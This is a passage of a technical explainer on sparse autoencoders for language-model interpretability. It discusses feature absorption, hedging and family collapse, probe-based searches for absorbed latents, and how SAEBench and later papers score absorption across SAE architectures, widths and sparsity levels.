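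Matryoshka SAEs make a similar trade-off. Their first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone, which discourages holes in general latents, but that group hedges because it is effectively a narrow SAE. The errors from absorption and hedging have opposite signs in the encoder, so they can partly cancel. In a toy SAE with one general and three specific features, giving the first group's loss a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect latents. In Gemma 2 2B, intermediate weights improved several benchmark scores, though Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso do not expect one weight to suit every feature.

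### Family collapse

In the spelling case, a specific latent displaces a general one. The reverse can also happen, with one general direction representing a whole family of features while the specific latents disappear. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *HiPACE* when this gives a lower training loss. They also call this feature absorption, but "family collapse" is a less confusing name.

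Their example is a family such as "apple", "banana" and "pear" under "fruit". Each member has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is shared by the family and rᵢ is the member's own. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so α measures how much the members differ from one another. If k members are present at once, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their own directions. The cost is the squared error plus λ for every latent that fires. The two pure strategies cost:

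- one latent per member: λk, with no error;
- one latent for the whole family: λ + α²k, because the SAE loses everything that distinguishes the members.

The family latent is at least as cheap when λ reaches

λc = α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the boundary is λ = 0.5 when two members are present and 0.375 when three are, and it approaches 0.25 as k grows. At λ = 0.45 with two members present, separate latents win because they cost 0.90 and the family latent costs 0.95. With three present, the family latent wins because it costs 1.20 and separate latents cost 1.35. When only one member is present, the family latent always loses, since it saves no firing and adds an error of α². This fits the spelling case, where each token is a single word, so the SAE would save no firings by replacing "short" with "starts with S". Unlike absorption, family collapse also adds to the error term.

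Zhang and colleagues first checked the formula on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and α. In every case, the point at which the family latent gave a lower loss for half the inputs was within about 5 per cent of the prediction. But this check involves no training and compares the losses of the same two strategies as the formula, so it mainly confirms that one typical value of k can stand in for a range of values. Trained TopK SAEs are a harder test, and 12 of 16 matched the predicted crossover to within one step of k. The other four, all with families of 16, kept a family latent alongside latents for what distinguishes the members, a mixture that the formula does not cover.

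The evidence from a real model comes from public SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, a small language model. For families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, Zhang and colleagues measured how much better the SAEs' decoder directions matched the family as a whole than its individual members. A higher boundary should make collapse less likely and this gap smaller. After they controlled for family size, the rank correlation between boundary and gap was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On held-out families, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Families with randomly swapped members did not reproduce these correlations.

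These correlations are strong, but they test the formula only loosely. The estimated boundary uses family size in place of k, so once family size is held constant, the remaining variation comes mostly from α. The result then means only that SAE decoder directions are less family-like when the family's members differ more. This agrees with the theory, but many other theories would predict it too.

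Zhang and colleagues had also preregistered a different measure, the share of single-member inputs on which the family's most common top latent came first. They required its correlation with the predicted boundary to be −0.6 or lower, but it was +0.41. They attribute this to family size, because any latent has a better chance of coming first in a small family. They then developed the decoder measure on one set of families and fixed it before scoring the others. Scoring a second set guards against a measure that fits the first by luck, but the original prediction still failed, and it failed on the larger Pythia-410m as well. Perhaps they should never have expected it to succeed, because k is 1 when a single member is present, and the formula then predicts no collapse at any λ.

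They also argue that hedging can't explain their findings, because the latents they checked have closely matching encoder and decoder directions (a median cosine similarity of 0.94). This seems to be a mistake, because *Feature Hedging* predicts a close match under hedging, while a mismatch is the sign of absorption. Training wider SAEs at the same sparsity would be a better test. The extra latents should separate the members if the shared directions came from a shortage of latents, but should make little difference if they came from the pressure to keep few latents active.

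### What "collapsed" can mean

Someone who reports that a latent has "collapsed" could mean any of these failures, and the terms in the literature don't help much. *Broken Latents* uses "absorption" loosely for any case in which latents learn the wrong mixture of features, and also calls all such cases "broken latents". *AbsTopK* (2025) describes "starts with B" as absorbed into "a more general latent" for "short". This reverses the direction of absorption, and "short" doesn't start with B.

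Zhang and colleagues separate three questions that the word "absorption" can cover: whether the SAE has a latent aligned with the general direction, whether specific latents fire on a given input, and whether a latent skips some of the cases it should cover. Their formula addresses only the first question, while the spelling experiments concern the third. Zhang and colleagues attribute this skipping to the dynamics of the L1 penalty, but the BatchTopK experiment shows that it also occurs without an L1 penalty.

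It is clearer to say which latents fire. For an input that mentions an apple, the possibilities look like this:

| Failure | "Fruit" latent | "Apple" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting without a general latent | Does not exist | Fires |
| Absorption | Silent | Fires and also adds "fruit" |
| Partial absorption | Fires too weakly | Fires and also adds some "fruit" |
| Hedging | Fires, with some "apple" mixed into its direction | Does not exist |
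| Family collapse | Fires | Does not exist |

Hedging and family collapse look much the same on a single input, and the difference lies in their causes.

Collapse and death can also occur together. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two latents and two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. One latent fires with activation 1 on both features and has decoder direction (½, ½), while the other latent is dead. The reconstruction error is (½, −½) on the first feature and (−½, ½) on the second. These errors cancel in the average gradient for the decoder direction. Both are also perpendicular to the decoder direction, so the encoder gets no gradient either. Training can stay stuck there, although two latents could represent the two features without any error. Resampling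 the dead latent could get training out of this state.

### Is a latent for "S-words except 'short'" broken?

One could object that only the label of the "starts with S" latent is wrong. Under the label "starts with S, except for 'short'", the latent may fire exactly where it should, and the SAE as a whole loses no information because the "short" latent adds the missing direction.

In the toy model this objection is hard to answer. The data contain only three kinds of activation: zero, f₁, and f₁ + f₂. We described them as a general feature that sometimes comes with a specific one, but we could equally describe them as two features, g₁ = f₁ and g₂ = f₁ + f₂, that never occur together. Under the second description, the fully absorbed SAE has found both features with one latent each. Both descriptions fit the data exactly, so no amount of training data from this model could show which is right.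 Tang and colleagues prove the more general result that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any of the true features.

The encoder and decoder directions don't show whether the general latent is damaged either. Under full absorption, its encoder direction is f₁ − f₂ and its decoder direction is f₁. This mismatch looks like damage, but a latent that fires on g₁ and not on g₂ needs to subtract f₂ in its encoder anyway, because g₁ and g₂ overlap.

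Two kinds of evidence could decide between the descriptions. The first is whether the feature varies in strength. If "starts with S" is sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker on the word "short", independently of everything else about the word, the activation contains two separate quantities and one latent can't reproduce both. This is why the general latent became active again as a correction in the toy experiment with varying strength. The second is how the language model uses the direction. If later layers use the same S direction from "short" as from "snake" to name the first letter, the model treats the two words alike even though the SAE doesn't. Chanin and colleagues found support for this in a real language model. When they removed the S probe direction from the "short" latent, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

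So the latent helps encode activations efficiently, but it is a poor detector for a feature that the model uses. Adding exceptions to its label helps only if we know all of them, and they depend on which words have their own latents in that particular SAE. Another SAE trained on the same activations could have different exceptions. For spelling, we can find them by checking every word, but for deception, nobody has a complete set of cases to check. But if the model did not use an S direction on "short", the latent should not fire there, and the label with exceptions would be correct.

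## Finding absorbed latents with probes and proxy latents

We can search for a latent's exceptions systematically with labelled inputs and a probe. Chanin and colleagues built such a search for the 26 first letters, and other researchers have reused much of it.

### The search step by step

1. Show the language model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then an unsolved one for a new word. Record the activation at the new word. Train a logistic-regression probe for each letter on 80 per cent of the words, and keep the other 20 per cent for evaluating both the probe and the latents.
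2. Choose a main latent for each letter. This is the latent whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the probe direction, or the one that a 1-sparse probe selects.
3. Train k-sparse probes with k = 2, 3 and so on. Add a latent to the main set as long as each addition raises the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) by more than 0.03.
4. Collect the words that the full probe correctly classifies as positive although every main latent is silent.
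5. For each of these words, list the latents that do fire and whose decoder direction points at least slightly along the probe direction. These are the candidate proxy latents.

Step 2 uses encoder directions because a main latent should detect the feature, and step 5 uses decoder directions because a proxy latent should add the feature to the reconstruction. Choosing the main latent was easy for first letters because only one or two latents stood out for most letters, and the two selection methods gave nearly identical results.

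Step 3 keeps ordinary feature splitting from counting as a failure. If the search treated only the lowercase "l" latent as the main one for L, it would record every capitalised L-word as a miss. In an SAE at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, raising k from 1 to 2 increases F1 by about 0.08 for this letter, and each later addition increases it by less than 0.01. For "N", which has no such split, every increase is below 0.01. Chanin and colleagues report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 separates the two patterns well, and they chose the midpoint, 0.03. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same threshold, with k up to 10, and extends the search from first letters to families of concepts.

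For the word "short", the last two steps identify the absorbing latent described earlier. It belongs to a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, whose main latent for S has an F1 of 0.81. The absorbing latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe direction. That is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but it is within the range of 0.05 to 0.15 that contains most of the absorbing latents Chanin and colleagues detected.

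Their cutoff for a candidate is lower still, at 0.025. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 coordinates, and the cosine similarity between two random directions in that space has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so roughly 12 per cent of random directions would pass. If 59 latents fire on a word, about seven would pass by chance. The cutoff only removes latents that obviously don't qualify. We then have to score the remaining candidates, either by how much of the probe direction they contribute or by what happens when we ablate them.

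### Precision and recall of first-letter latents

Chanin and colleagues compared probes and main latents across Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models. They used every SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The model names first letters with high accuracy, so it contains the first-letter information.

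No SAE matched the probe. Main latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 varies by letter. For rare letters such as Z, it was the lowest L0 they tested.

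A probe can score higher than a latent even without absorption, because the probe is trained on the labels and can use all 2,304 coordinates to fit them, while an SAE latent is trained without labels to help reconstruct activations. An F1 score also doesn't show which kind of error a latent makes. A latent with perfect precision and a recall of 0.68 has an F1 of 0.81, and so does one with perfect recall and a precision of 0.68, but only the first fails to fire on some positive examples, which are the ones to check for absorption.

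A high activation threshold can also cause low recall, even without absorption. Gemma Scope SAEs use the JumpReLU activation function, which sets a latent to zero unless its pre-activation exceeds a learned threshold. Training for a lower L0 can raise these thresholds, so that the S latent misses words on which the S direction is weak. Step 4 will collect those words along with the absorbed ones. Scoring the candidates should separate the two cases, because if no other latent supplies the missing S direction, most of it will be in the error term.

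### How the search can go wrong

The labels may not fit the concept. Suppose we test the earlier unit that tracks French nouns with the label "French text". It misses every French verb, the probe classifies the verbs correctly, and a latent for French verbs becomes a candidate proxy. The search then reports absorption, although the two latents track different things. A label that is too narrow can hide absorption. If we label only lowercase words as starting with S, we never test whether the S latent fires on "SHORT", so we miss any absorption there. Annotators might also disagree about whether a white lie counts as deception, and then we couldn't tell whether a deception latent that doesn't fire on white lies is absorbed or correct.

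Step 4 uses only words that the probe classifies correctly, so if the probe is weak, the search misses absorption on all the others. The probe can also classify a word correctly without having learned to detect its first letter. If "short" is in the training set and "Short" is in the test set, the probe may have learned to recognise the word instead. The probe direction will then overlap with the "short" latent because both represent the word, and the search will produce a false positive. A random split doesn't prevent this unless it puts all variants of a word in the same set.

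Even a perfect probe may not point along the direction that the model uses. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (y + n, n), where y is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and n is unrelated variation. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives y exactly, so the best probe direction is (1, −1). But the feature changes only the first coordinate. A latent with decoder direction (0, −1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the probe direction, although it adds nothing along (1, 0). Whether this is a false alarm depends on how later layers use the activation. A probe can't measure that, so Chanin and colleagues follow the search with ablation.

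The set of main latents may also omit a latent that belongs there, which the search will then count as a proxy. The F1 threshold makes this more likely when the main latents are already good. Suppose they have perfect precision and a recall of 0.60, and another latent covers a further 5 per cent of the positive words without any false positives. Adding it raises F1 from 0.750 to 0.788, which is enough to meet the threshold. If recall is already 0.90, adding the same latent raises F1 only from 0.947 to 0.974, so it is left out of the main set even if it is a harmless split.

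An absorbing latent can also get into the main set, and then the search records no miss on its words. Whether this happens depends partly on whether we count each word once or every time it occurs. A latent for "she" covers a tiny share of the S-words in a list with one entry per word, but "she" is common enough in ordinary text that the same latent might raise F1 by more than 0.03.

There is some evidence that the latents chosen for first letters affect the model's answers. Chanin and colleagues set the main latent for a word's real first letter to zero and set the main latent for another letter to its average activation on words that start with that letter. In the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer to the new letter. But the results for individual words varied a lot around the average, with the edit working completely on some words and having no effect on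 others.

### Mismatched encoder and decoder directions

Most latents in a large SAE have no labels. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions might reveal absorption without them. In their toy model, full absorption leaves both the general and the specific latent with a cosine similarity of only 0.71 between the two directions.

In a real SAE the mismatch may be far too small to notice. We can estimate it for "short" by treating the S probe direction as the feature's own direction. Suppose the encoder and decoder directions of the "short" latent match except for the S component in the decoder. Since that component is only 0.12, their cosine similarity is

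√(1 − 0.12²) ≈ 0.993

The general latent also hardly changes. The "short" part of the activation is about eight times as large as the S part, so the encoder of the S latent has to subtract only about 0.12 of the "short" direction for the latent to stop firing. This again gives a similarity of about 0.993. Lowering the similarity to 0.71 would take roughly 70 exceptions of this size, all in perpendicular directions.

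Encoder-decoder mismatches also have other causes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes encoder directions as gates that have to be nearly perpendicular to typical activations to keep the latents from firing too often. Decoder directions don't have this constraint, so a healthy latent may well have a mismatch. Tied SAEs, such as those in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), can't have a mismatch, even when their latents represent mixtures of features.

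Comparing pairs of latents is more specific. In the toy model with partial or full absorption, the decoder directions of the general and specific latents overlap, but the general latent's encoder direction is exactly perpendicular to the specific latent's decoder direction:

(f₁ − δf₂) · (f₂ + δf₁) = δ − δ = 0

This pattern identifies which latent might have absorbed which. But an SAE that correctly separates two overlapping features would show the same pattern, so the pair still needs testing.

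Some researchers look for hierarchies by counting how often latents fire together. *Tree SAE* uses a measure called activation coverage, the share of a specific latent's firings on which a general latent also fires. High coverage is meant to show that the general latent is the parent of the specific one. Coverage is a poor test for absorption, because under full absorption the parent never fires with the child and coverage is zero. It also produces false pairs. In an SAE on GPT-2, one latent with no clear meaning fired on 20 per cent of tokens and so appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents. Another latent, for expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", seemed to have a child that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent also fires weakly on those words.

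*Tree SAE* trains a probe to predict when the child latent fires, then requires the decoder directions of both the parent and child latents to align with the probe direction. This method needs no human labels and could be adapted to look for absorption. A pair that passes the alignment test but has low coverage would be a good candidate.

### Latents that vanish from a more specific prompt

A yellow shovel is still a shovel. If latents simply list the properties of a thing, those that fire on "shovel" should go on firing when the text says "yellow shovel", and any that fall silent might have lost their place to a more specific latent. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 sequences of prompts. Each sequence starts with "This is a" and a noun, and then adds up to five adjectives before the noun. They recorded which latents fired on the noun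 each time and calculated

lost-latent rate = (latents that fire on the noun alone but not with the adjectives) / (latents that fire on the noun alone)

The rate was typically between 20 and 60 per cent. It rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the model, and the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. The models were five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each SAE had between 16,000 and 262,000 latents.

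Some loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE because only k latents can be active at once. If k is 64 and the adjective brings in 10 new latents, 10 old ones have to drop out, which is about 16 per cent. But SAEs without a fixed k lost latents at similar rates. Such losses are not inevitable for SAEs in general, however. Bolik and colleagues found that, on artificial activations with independent features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the expected latents when two features were combined.

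Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of the loss. The Gemma 3 SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, whose training discourages absorption, yet they showed broadly the same trends as the other SAEs. If absorption were the main cause, the Gemma 3 SAEs should have behaved differently.

This argument has a gap, because all the Matryoshka SAEs in the study were trained on Gemma 3 and all the ordinary ones on other models. A difference between the models could have hidden a difference between the types of SAE. Training both types on the same layer of one model, at the same L0, would be a fairer comparison. The conclusion is still plausible, because absorption requires a specific latent to take over, and an SAE with 16,000 latents is unlikely to have one for yellow shovels.

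Bolik and colleagues also looked at the pre-activations of lost latents that had fired at an earlier layer. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80 per cent of these latents had pre-activations near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. In Mistral 7B, almost all were negative. The researchers interpret a value near zero as a sign that the latent's direction is only weakly present, and a negative value as a sign of active suppression. This doesn't help to distinguish absorption from absence, because in the toy model a fully absorbed latent and a latent whose feature is missing both have a pre-activation of exactly zero.

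Interference is another possible cause. SAE directions overlap, so adding the directions for "yellow" could push an unrelated latent below its threshold. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added random combinations of decoder directions to the noun's activation. In Gemma models, this could produce losses similar in size to the real ones, but mainly in early and middle layers. The real losses grew with depth. They conclude that interference may contribute but can't explain the whole pattern.

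Many of the lost latents may have stopped firing because the feature they track was no longer present. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes directly after "a", but in "This is a yellow shovel" it doesn't. A latent that tracks nouns directly after an article should stop firing on "shovel" when the first adjective is added, and further adjectives should make no difference. That would fit the finding that the first adjective causes the largest loss. The lost-latent rate doesn't distinguish such a latent from one that tracks shovels and has wrongly stopped firing. To tell them apart, we would need a probe for a property that the adjective doesn't change, such as being a tool, and a check of which latents carry the probe's direction before and after the adjective is added.

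## Measuring how much of a feature each latent carries

Once we have a probe direction, we can calculate exactly how much of it each latent supplies. Write u for the probe direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product x · u, or projection, measures how far the activation points along u. Taking the dot product of u with every term in the exact decomposition of x gives

x · u = Σᵢ zᵢ (dᵢ · u) + b_dec · u + e · u

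Like the decomposition, this holds exactly for every input, so the projection is the sum of contributions from the latents, the constant b_dec and the error term. Each latent contributes its activation times dᵢ · u. If decoder directions have length 1, dᵢ · u is the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and the probe direction.

A latent's projection share is its contribution divided by the total:

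share of latent i = zᵢ (dᵢ · u) / (x · u)

All the shares, including those of b_dec and the error term, sum to 1, but a single share can be negative or greater than 1.

Since the share depends on activation as well as direction, a latent can have a large share even if it points only slightly along u. Chanin and colleagues found that the "short" latent has low cosine similarity with the S probe but fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction. Ranking latents by cosine similarity alone would probably miss it.

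In the toy model of absorption, the specific latent's share equals the degree of absorption, δ. If u is the general feature's direction and both features are present, the specific latent contributes δ and the general latent contributes 1 − δ, out of a total of 1. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar fraction, α, to describe both absorption and feature splitting. In its model, α is 1 for both full absorption and splitting, so a high share alone doesn't distinguish the two.

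### The SAEBench scores

SAEBench has used projection shares in two ways. The first is a yes/no rule that Karvonen and colleagues gave in December 2024, which later work calls full absorption. A word counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, the main latents do not, and some other latent that fires has a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe direction and a projection share of at least 0.4. Chanin and colleagues had proposed a minimum projection share but did not specify its value.

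In the March 2025 paper, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the yes/no rule with a fraction. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents, and A the total contribution of the absorbing latents, counting only latents that contribute a positive amount. The score for a word is

absorption score = A / (A + M)

provided that the probe classifies the word correctly, M is less than x · u, and A / (x · u) reaches a minimum share. Otherwise the score is 0. Averaging over all the test words that the probe classifies correctly gives the mean fractional absorption score. (The benchmark's charts show 1 minus this score, so that higher is better.)

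The formula allows for a minimum cosine similarity, a minimum share and a maximum number of absorbing latents. The published settings of −1, 0 and the size of the whole dictionary exclude nothing, so A is the sum of every positive contribution from outside the main set.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, from June 2026, reports both kinds of score with stricter settings for the mean:

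| Setting | SAEBench yes/no rule (2024) | SAEBench fraction (2025) | Full absorption (2026) | Mean absorption (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latents | Fail to classify the word | Contribute less than the whole projection | All below 10⁻⁸ | Contribute less than the whole projection |
| Absorbing latents | One | Any number | The largest contributor | Up to three |
| Minimum cosine similarity | 0.025 | None | 0.025 | 0.1 |
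| Minimum share | 0.4 | None | 0.4 | 0.4 combined |

The 2026 scores are averaged first over the words for each letter, then over only the letters whose probe has an F1 above 0.6. Averaging by letter gives a rare letter as much weight as a common one such as S.

Because of these differences, scores from the two papers cannot be compared, even where both are called mean absorption. In the 2026 paper, the mean for TopK SAEs with an L0 of 60 is 11.6 per cent, lower than the full-absorption rate of 22.0 per cent. This should not happen, because a fully absorbed word has M = 0 and should score 1 in the mean. Under the stated rules, only the higher cosine cutoff can explain it. The cutoff of 0.1 is in the middle of the usual range for absorbing latents, so it could exclude many of them.

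### Five words with the same projection

Suppose five words each have a projection of 10, and every contributing latent outside the main set has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction. The last three columns give the scores under the different rules.

| Word | Main latent | Other latents | Bias and error | Full absorption | SAEBench fraction | 2026 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
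| One proxy | 0 | 6 | 4 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Four proxies | 0 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 | 2 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Partial absorption | 3 | 5 | 2 | No | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Healthy main latent | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.05 | 0 |
| Missed feature | 0 | 0.2 | 9.8 | No | 1 | 0 |

With one proxy, an activation of 50 contributes 50 × 0.12 = 6, or 60 per cent of the projection, and the word counts as fully absorbed. With four proxies, latents outside the main set contribute 80 per cent of the projection, but none of them reaches 40 per cent alone. The yes/no rule therefore misses the word with four proxies, even though more of the feature has moved to other latents, while both fractional scores detect the absorption.

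In the missed-feature case, the SAEBench fraction gives the word the maximum score even though almost none of the feature has moved to other latents and nearly all of it is in the error term. This flaw arises because the fraction divides by A + M, the part of the feature that the latents represent, instead of by the whole projection. Since M is zero, even a tiny positive A gives a score of 1. A latent that stays inactive because its threshold is too high could therefore raise the benchmark's absorption score without any absorption. Requiring a minimum share of 0.4 or reporting the error term's share alongside the score would prevent this.

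### Advantages over ablation

Chanin and colleagues originally identified absorbing latents by measuring how ablating them affected the model's spelling. In Gemma 2 2B, this stops working after layer 17, because by around layer 18 attention (the mechanism that carries information between positions in the text) has moved the first letter from the word to the position where the model answers. Ablating a latent at the word then has little effect, even if the latent carries the letter. The projection identity needs only the activation at the word, so it works at every layer.

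Computing each latent's share of a feature also doesn't require a task. To measure an ablation's effect on spelling, we have to prompt the model so that it reliably names the letter in a single token. Many features have no equivalent prompt, but we can still compute shares for them if we have labelled examples and a good probe.

Projection shares also take less compute, since finding them requires only a few dot products and no further runs of the language model. The complete SAEBench absorption test is still the slowest of the seven evaluations that Karvonen and colleagues timed. On one consumer graphics card, it takes about 26 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents, after 33 minutes of setup that can be reused for other SAEs.

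The original measure also requires that the main latents not fire and that one absorbing latent dominate. When Karvonen and colleagues inspected SAEs by hand, they often found main latents that still fired weakly, or several latents that shared the missing contribution. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved one or both patterns. Chanin and colleagues had expected their count to be too low for this reason. They don't consider the broader measure better for every purpose, because partial absorption matters less when a latent is used as a yes/no detector.

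The price of these advantages is causal evidence, because a share, like the probe behind it, doesn't show what later layers use.

### Overlap, cancellation and chance

A latent can have a positive share without having absorbed anything, because features may overlap. Suppose the S feature has direction f, another feature has direction g, and their cosine similarity is 0.3. A perfect SAE reconstructs the activation 10f + 10g with one latent per feature. The activation's projection onto f is 13, and the latent for g supplies 3 of that, so the SAEBench fraction is 3/13, or about 0.23.

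The same SAE and activation can score 0.23 or 0, depending on the probe. If g varies independently of the first letter, a well-trained probe can learn a direction perpendicular to g, so the latent for g contributes nothing and the score is 0. The overlap is harder for the probe to remove when the other feature nearly always occurs with S, as the feature for "short" does, and those are the cases where we most suspect absorption.

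Negative contributions cause a different problem. Suppose the main latent contributes 8 to the projection, two other latents contribute +5 and −5, and the error term contributes 2. The other two latents cancel out, so they have replaced none of the main latent's contribution, but the SAEBench fraction counts only the +5 and gives a score of 5/13, or about 0.38. If the main latent contributed 10 and the error term 0, the score would drop to 0 because the main latent would account for the whole projection, even though the other two latents' contributions had not changed.

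The projection also depends on the choice of zero point. If an S-word has a projection of 10 and words that don't start with S average 4, only 6 of the 10 distinguishes the S-word from the others. We could correct for this by subtracting each latent's average contribution on those other words. The identity still holds after the subtraction, and b_dec drops out because it is the same for every word.

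With many latents firing, small overlaps also add up by chance. Take an SAE with an L0 of 59 in a space of 2,304 coordinates, as in the "short" example, and suppose that all 59 latents fire equally strongly. The main latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the probe direction. If the other 58 point in random directions, about 29 will have a slightly positive cosine similarity, averaging 0.017. Together they add 29 × 0.017 ≈ 0.49, and the SAEBench fraction is

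0.49 / (0.49 + 0.60) ≈ 0.45

Some words would score 0 because the main latent already covers the whole projection. If bias and error contribute nothing on balance, that happens about half the time, so the average would still be above 0.2 with no absorption. At an L0 of 320, the same calculation gives about 0.82 for the words that score above 0. These figures aren't estimates for any actual SAE, because real latents fire with very different strengths and don't point in random directions. But they show that the chance level could be substantial and could rise with L0.

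A score of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without a random-direction baseline. One way to build one is to keep the activations of all latents outside the main set, replace their decoder directions with those of randomly chosen latents from the same SAE, and recompute A. Repeating this many times would show how much of the score comes from overlaps unrelated to the letter.

SAEBench doesn't include such a baseline. It compares SAEs with principal component analysis, which describes activations using perpendicular directions of greatest variation, but this comparison doesn't measure chance overlap among an SAE's own latents. Karvonen and colleagues also tested SAEs on a language model with random weights, but they didn't measure absorption there because the test requires a model that represents first letters.

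A random direction is much less likely to pass under the stricter 2026 settings. In the 4,096-dimensional activations of Mistral 7B, it almost never reaches a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the probe. Even in GPT-2, which has only 768 dimensions, about 3 in 1,000 random directions would pass.

### Scores by architecture, width and L0

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven architectures on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and a wide range of L0. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in the usual range of L0, and ReLU SAEs had the most. Better reconstruction did not always come with less absorption. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, preserved the model's predictions better than p-annealed SAEs, whose sparsity penalty moves closer to L0 during training. But the p-annealed SAEs consistently had less absorption.

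Absorption increased with width for every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. It also increased with width in the Gemma Scope SAEs, up to a million latents, on both the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Higher L0 reduced absorption, as the theory predicts. If the chance level rises with L0, the real reduction may be larger than the measured one.

In the benchmark's December 2024 release, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other designs. In the later release, after retraining with a better recipe, they had the most. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a large number of dead latents. This makes sense, because a dead latent can't absorb anything, and an SAE with many of them is effectively narrower. The switch from the yes/no rule to the fraction may also explain some of the reversal. In any case, a low absorption score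 doesn't show that an SAE is good if most of its latents are dead.

Experiments on GPT-2 gave different results. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* compares TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with its own design, SASA, in which small groups of latents are active or inactive together. A group can therefore represent a feature that varies in several dimensions, such as the day of the week. All the SAEs compared below have 24,576 decoder directions and were trained on the same data. The figures are mean first-letter absorption in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

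| SAE | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 |
| SASA | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 |

Here absorption rises with L0, and Matryoshka SAEs show the most of it. The paper also tested dictionaries half and twice as wide, and Matryoshka SAEs had the highest mean absorption in five of the nine combinations of width and L0. There was no consistent trend with width.

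Random variation between training runs is too small to explain the conflict with SAEBench. The two papers use different scoring rules, but the difference between their language models may matter more. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption scores on Pythia-160m, which is about the size of GPT-2, also followed different patterns from those on Gemma. They suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly. If so, the probe directions in GPT-2 may approximate the first-letter features poorly, and that error would affect all the shares. Testing both scoring rules on the same SAEs would show how much of the conflict comes from the rules.

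### From first letters to concept families

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* also measures absorption for ten families of concepts, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. For each family, a probe learns to distinguish occurrences of its members in ordinary text from other tokens. The rest of the procedure follows the first-letter test, except that a whole SASA group counts as one unit.

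At an L0 of 120 on GPT-2, with 24,576 decoder directions as before, the scores in per cent are:

| SAE | Letters, mean | Letters, full | Families, mean | Families, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7 | 22.8 | 52.7 | 25.0 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3 | 21.4 | 55.2 | 29.6 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5 | 35.0 | 46.4 | 25.2 |
| SASA | 11.3 | 8.7 | 23.9 | 10.9 |

These results suggest that low recall also occurs for features other than spelling. For about a quarter of the family words that the probe recognizes, the main latents of an ordinary SAE are inactive and another latent contributes at least 40 per cent of the projection.

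Some of that may not be absorption. Suppose an SAE has an accurate latent for each of 16 equally common animals and none for animals in general. If the first-letter test's limit of ten main latents also applies to families, the main set can cover only ten animals. The other six latents would count as absorbing, and the score could reach 37.5 per cent. But this is splitting without a general latent, and every animal latent fires where it should.

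Scoring whole groups also gives SASA an advantage, because a group of six latents can cover more of a family than one latent can. In a narrower dictionary with 12,288 decoder directions, SASA's mean family absorption at an L0 of 120 was 25.5 per cent with groups of six but 51.4 per cent with groups of two. Ordinary SAEs of the same width scored between 49.7 and 52.2 per cent. First-letter absorption, which the paper scores separately for each latent, stayed between 12 and 15 per cent for all group sizes. The lower family absorption with larger groups may reflect better representation of families or just the larger units being scored.

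SASA's low first-letter scores don't have this problem, but SASA reconstructs activations somewhat less accurately. Replacing activations with SASA's reconstructions preserved 98.7 per cent of the model's predictive performance, measured against zeroing the activations, while the ordinary SAEs preserved at least 99.6 per cent.

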